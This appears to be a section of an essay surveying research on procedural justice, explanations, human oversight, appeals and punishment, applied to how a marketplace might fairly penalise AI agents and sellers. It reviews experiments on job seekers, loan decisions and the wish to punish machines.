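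Competence matters too, at least for whether people rely on a robot. According to *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers*, people follow robots mainly on practical tasks, such as estimating a quantity, and much less on social questions. Social norms don't seem to influence people more than uncertainty about the task and the robot's performance does. People may therefore tolerate a delivery robot that never says "excuse me" if it brings the right parcel. They are more likely to resent one that jumps queues, because it makes the people in line wait longer.

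These experiments mostly measured brief reactions in games, so they can't show whether people would put up with a rude machine for months. They do suggest that designers should prioritize norms that protect other people's interests. A machine that breaks one of these norms might limit the damage by admitting it, since people tend to forgive those who acknowledge their mistakes, but buyers may soon want a refund too.

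### Procedural justice

Procedural justice theory holds that people judge an authority by how it makes decisions as well as by the decisions themselves. Legal psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, and Chen and colleagues cite evidence that people obey the law partly because they think it is fair. A common version of the theory, associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler, has four elements. Voice means people can give their side before the authority decides. Neutrality means the authority applies the same rules to everyone and bases its decision on facts. Respect means the authority treats people with dignity and takes their rights seriously. Trustworthy motives means the authority sincerely tries to do what is right for the people affected.

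The marketplace can offer voice by letting a seller respond before a suspension, and neutrality by applying the same threshold to every listing. Good motives are harder to show, because sellers will probably consider the motives of the company that runs the software. If that company also sells headphones, a suspended competitor has good reason to be suspicious, even if the monitor is impartial.

Psychologists disagree about why procedure matters. Some think people want control over the outcome, so they value an appeal because it may correct a mistake. Others think people value fair treatment because it signals that the authority respects them as members of the group. Wang and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which people judged a procedure fairer if they could speak, even when it was too late to change the decision. This result supports the second explanation.

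Wang and colleagues tested these explanations by having each job seeker make eight choices between pairs of hiring systems with randomly varied features. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. Offering an appeal raised the chance that a job seeker would choose a system by about 16 percentage points on average. This effect changed by less than 3 points between the lowest and highest error rates, whereas it should have grown with the error rate if people valued appeals only for correcting mistakes.

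The result counts against the simplest version of the error-correction explanation, but it doesn't prove that people value appeals as a sign of respect. Job seekers may have expected appeals to work badly in a system that made so many mistakes. The choices were also hypothetical, and appealing took no time or effort.

### Explanations, human involvement and appeals

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied explanations, human oversight and appeals together. They asked 267 people about a bank that had refused a loan to a fictional customer called Kim. Their results and those of the other experiments are on different scales, so the numbers below are comparable only within a row:

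| Experiment | Measure | Explanation | Human involvement | Hearing or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Fairness, 1 to 7 | Higher ratings if people could follow the reasoning | +0.47 for a human judge | +0.30 for a hearing |
| Yurrita and colleagues | Fairness, −3 to 3 | Accounted for 22% of the remaining variation in ratings of the information | No detectable effect of oversight | Accounted for 14% of the remaining variation in ratings of the procedure |
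| Henning and Langenbach | Fairness, 1 to 7 | +1.1 to +1.2 for specific reasons, if a machine decided | About +0.2 with specific reasons, more than +0.47 without | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | Chance of choosing a system | +13 points | +27 points | +16 points |

In the second row, "remaining variation" means the variation that the other features did not account for.

Giving specific reasons for a decision has the most consistent support. In the daycare letters, one such reason was that the chosen centres had no free places, and another was that the mother might have received an offer if she had considered centres further away. These two styles of explanation worked about equally well across the three situations. Specific reasons also narrowed the gap between ratings of automated and human decisions, because they raised ratings of the automated ones more. For the headphone seller,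 "your listing says twenty hours and the data sheet says twelve" should therefore work better than "you have violated our policies".

The results for human involvement conflict. The job seekers valued it more than any other procedural feature, and about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%, but it made no detectable difference to ratings of Kim's loan. Wang and colleagues think this may be because the humans in their study made the final decision, whereas the bank's human only supervised the algorithm. Choosing between two systems may also have made the difference more noticeable. In Kim's case, oversight slightly lowered ratings of consistency and freedom from bias, perhaps because people associate human judgement with favouritism. Still, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement.

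People may give a human reviewer more credit than the reviewer deserves. Job seekers chose between a system in which AI made suggestions and a person decided every case, and one in which AI rejected some applicants and a person chose among the rest. A person would see the applications that AI wanted to reject only in the first system. Yet job seekers preferred the first system by just 3 percentage points, and the preference didn't grow with the error rate.

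A right of appeal helped in both experiments that offered one, but people still did not feel that Kim had much say. On the scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's say at −1.84 on average without a right to contest the decision, −0.81 if Kim could contest the decision itself, and −0.65 if Kim could contest the use of the decision-maker. Yurrita and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which none of the appeal designs improved perceived fairness.

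How an institution handles appeals may explain some of this disappointment. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) describes social media users who complained about unclear instructions, appeals that got no reply and having no human to contact. It also cites research in which people thought an appeal was less fair if the original decision-maker heard it.

Independent audits for bias were the least popular feature in the hiring study, raising the chance of choosing a system by only 7 points. An audit may protect thousands of applicants, but it gives a rejected applicant nothing they can use themselves. Similarly, a marketplace that has people review a random sample of suspensions should expect little gratitude, even though these reviews may be the only protection for innocent sellers who never appeal.

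### The wish to punish a machine

When an agent causes serious harm, some people want to see it punished. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies with 3,559 participants in total. In the main study, 3,315 Americans read about an AI program, a robot or a human committing an offence in medicine or war.

On a four-point scale from 0 to 3, participants' wish to punish the AI programs and robots averaged 1.42, compared with 2.41 for humans. Yet they rated the machines' awareness of what they were doing at only 0.54. On another scale, from −2 to 2, they doubted that punishment would deter the machine (−0.75) or give it what it deserved (−0.89), but were more optimistic that it could learn from its mistakes (0.55).

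The participants wanted to punish the machines but also opposed letting them own assets (−0.96), which would leave a court with nothing to take away. Not all of them held these conflicting views, since many assigned the machines no punishment at all. Lima and colleagues suggest that some people may have wanted to reform the machine, or to teach other people that its action was wrong. Retraining the agent and publishing the result might satisfy those who wanted reform.

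Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which victims remain dissatisfied because the law punishes the wrong party or imposes a penalty that doesn't feel like punishment. Fining the developer may not satisfy someone who blames the agent, and deleting one copy of a program may not feel like a penalty. They think ignoring these feelings could make the law seem less legitimate, and they call for research on what would satisfy victims.

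Some philosophers reply that people can learn to control the wish for revenge. Satisfying it too easily is also dangerous, because a company could publicly delete an agent to distract attention from its own decisions. Participants in the main study also blamed the people and companies behind the machine, and Lima and colleagues think shared liability would fit this view. The marketplace could therefore publish both what happened to the agent and what its operator paid.

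### What the public wants first

Most of the survey evidence concerns AI at work. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which most Americans opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision. About two in three would rather not apply to a company where AI had any part in that decision. In a 2025 Pew survey, American workers were more worried than hopeful about the future use of AI at work.

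The job seekers in the 2026 study gave the most weight to human involvement, followed by appeals. The option of a human evaluation from the start and an explanation came next, with about equal weight, and independent audits came last. But this ranking comes from people whom software would evaluate, and they might want different things from an agent that shops for them. The study also did not include compensation or a named person responsible for mistakes among the options.

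The case for naming someone therefore rests more on argument than on survey evidence. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) argue that each agent's actions should be clearly traceable to the person or organisation that authorised it. They warn that accountability can disappear in practice when authority passes through a long chain of agents and platforms, even if technical records still show who did what. For example, a buyer might learn that a purchase went through six companies, each of which refers complaints to the next.

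### Democratic control of algorithmic institutions

A right of appeal gives people a say in their own cases but not in the rules. In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) argue that algorithms are institutions because they set rules that shape how people interact and who gets what. An AI agent can be both an institution and an actor. For example, an agent that ranks listings and also sells headphones would help set the conditions under which it competes.

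Since people can't keep up with machines, the usual response is to control agents with more software, such as systems for identity, registration and licensing. Almeida and colleagues object that each new layer leaves people with less to decide. They want people to define and record each agent's objectives and to lead the audits. They also want authority spread among many centres, with local trials that include the people affected, rather than large councils of stakeholders. Their example is GovAI, an Australian platform on which public servants develop and test AI tools.

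The criticism applies to many of the designs for monitors, registers and automatic penalties. But GovAI is weak evidence for the alternative, because public servants testing tools for their own work are in a very different position from citizens controlling agents that trade with strangers.

*Full-Stack Alignment* notes that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, while technology changes rapidly. A public vote on each suspended listing would be impractical, but people could decide the questions that change slowly, such as which claims count as misleading and how severe a penalty can be, and leave software to apply the answers. This resembles Ostrom's separation of everyday rules from the rules for changing them. This division works less well if agents find a new kind of abuse every week, so officials would also need temporary powers that expire unless the public renews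 them.

Participants may also be unrepresentative. A large seller can pay someone to attend every consultation, while a person who buys headphones once in three years will probably never hear about any of them. The marketplace could choose buyers at random and pay them to take part, but small panels will miss some groups. If 5% of buyers are blind and depend on an agent to read listings aloud, a random panel of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of them. The marketplace could reserve places for such groups, but someone would have to decide which groups qualify.

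Consultation can also produce undeserved acceptance. If people think a procedure is fairer because they could speak, even when it was too late to affect the decision, a company could gain approval by consulting people and ignoring what they say. This would be harder to hide if the company published every proposal it received, along with the resulting rule change or its reason for refusing.

### Conditions for acceptance

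The evidence gives moderate support to several conditions, but most of it comes from people's opinions of a single decision about a person or from research on human institutions:

| Condition | Support | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A specific reason for each penalty | Fairly consistent | Single decisions |
| Few wrongful penalties | One large experiment | Single decisions |
| A way to be heard or to appeal | Mostly positive | Single decisions |
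| A new judge for each appeal | Positive | Inferred from human institutions |
| A person who makes the final decision | Mixed | Single decisions |
| Consequences for the people behind the agent | Indirect | Opinions about single offences in medicine and war |
| A say in making the rules | Positive | Inferred from human institutions, such as shared fisheries |

Applying any of these findings to an institution that judges agents assumes that people would respond to agents as they did to John and Kim. Both were people, and participants may have sympathised with them in a way they would not with a seller's software. They might care less about giving an agent a hearing, unless they thought of the small merchant who would lose a week's income.

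The experiments also focused mainly on the person who lost the decision. In a marketplace, a procedure that satisfies the accused seller may annoy buyers. Suppose a listing falsely states how long a pair of headphones will last and attracts 40 orders a day. If the marketplace waits three days for the seller's reply before removing the listing, buyers will place another 120 orders. The marketplace could protect those buyers by hiding the listing immediately and holding the hearing before any suspension, but an innocent seller would then lose three days of sales.
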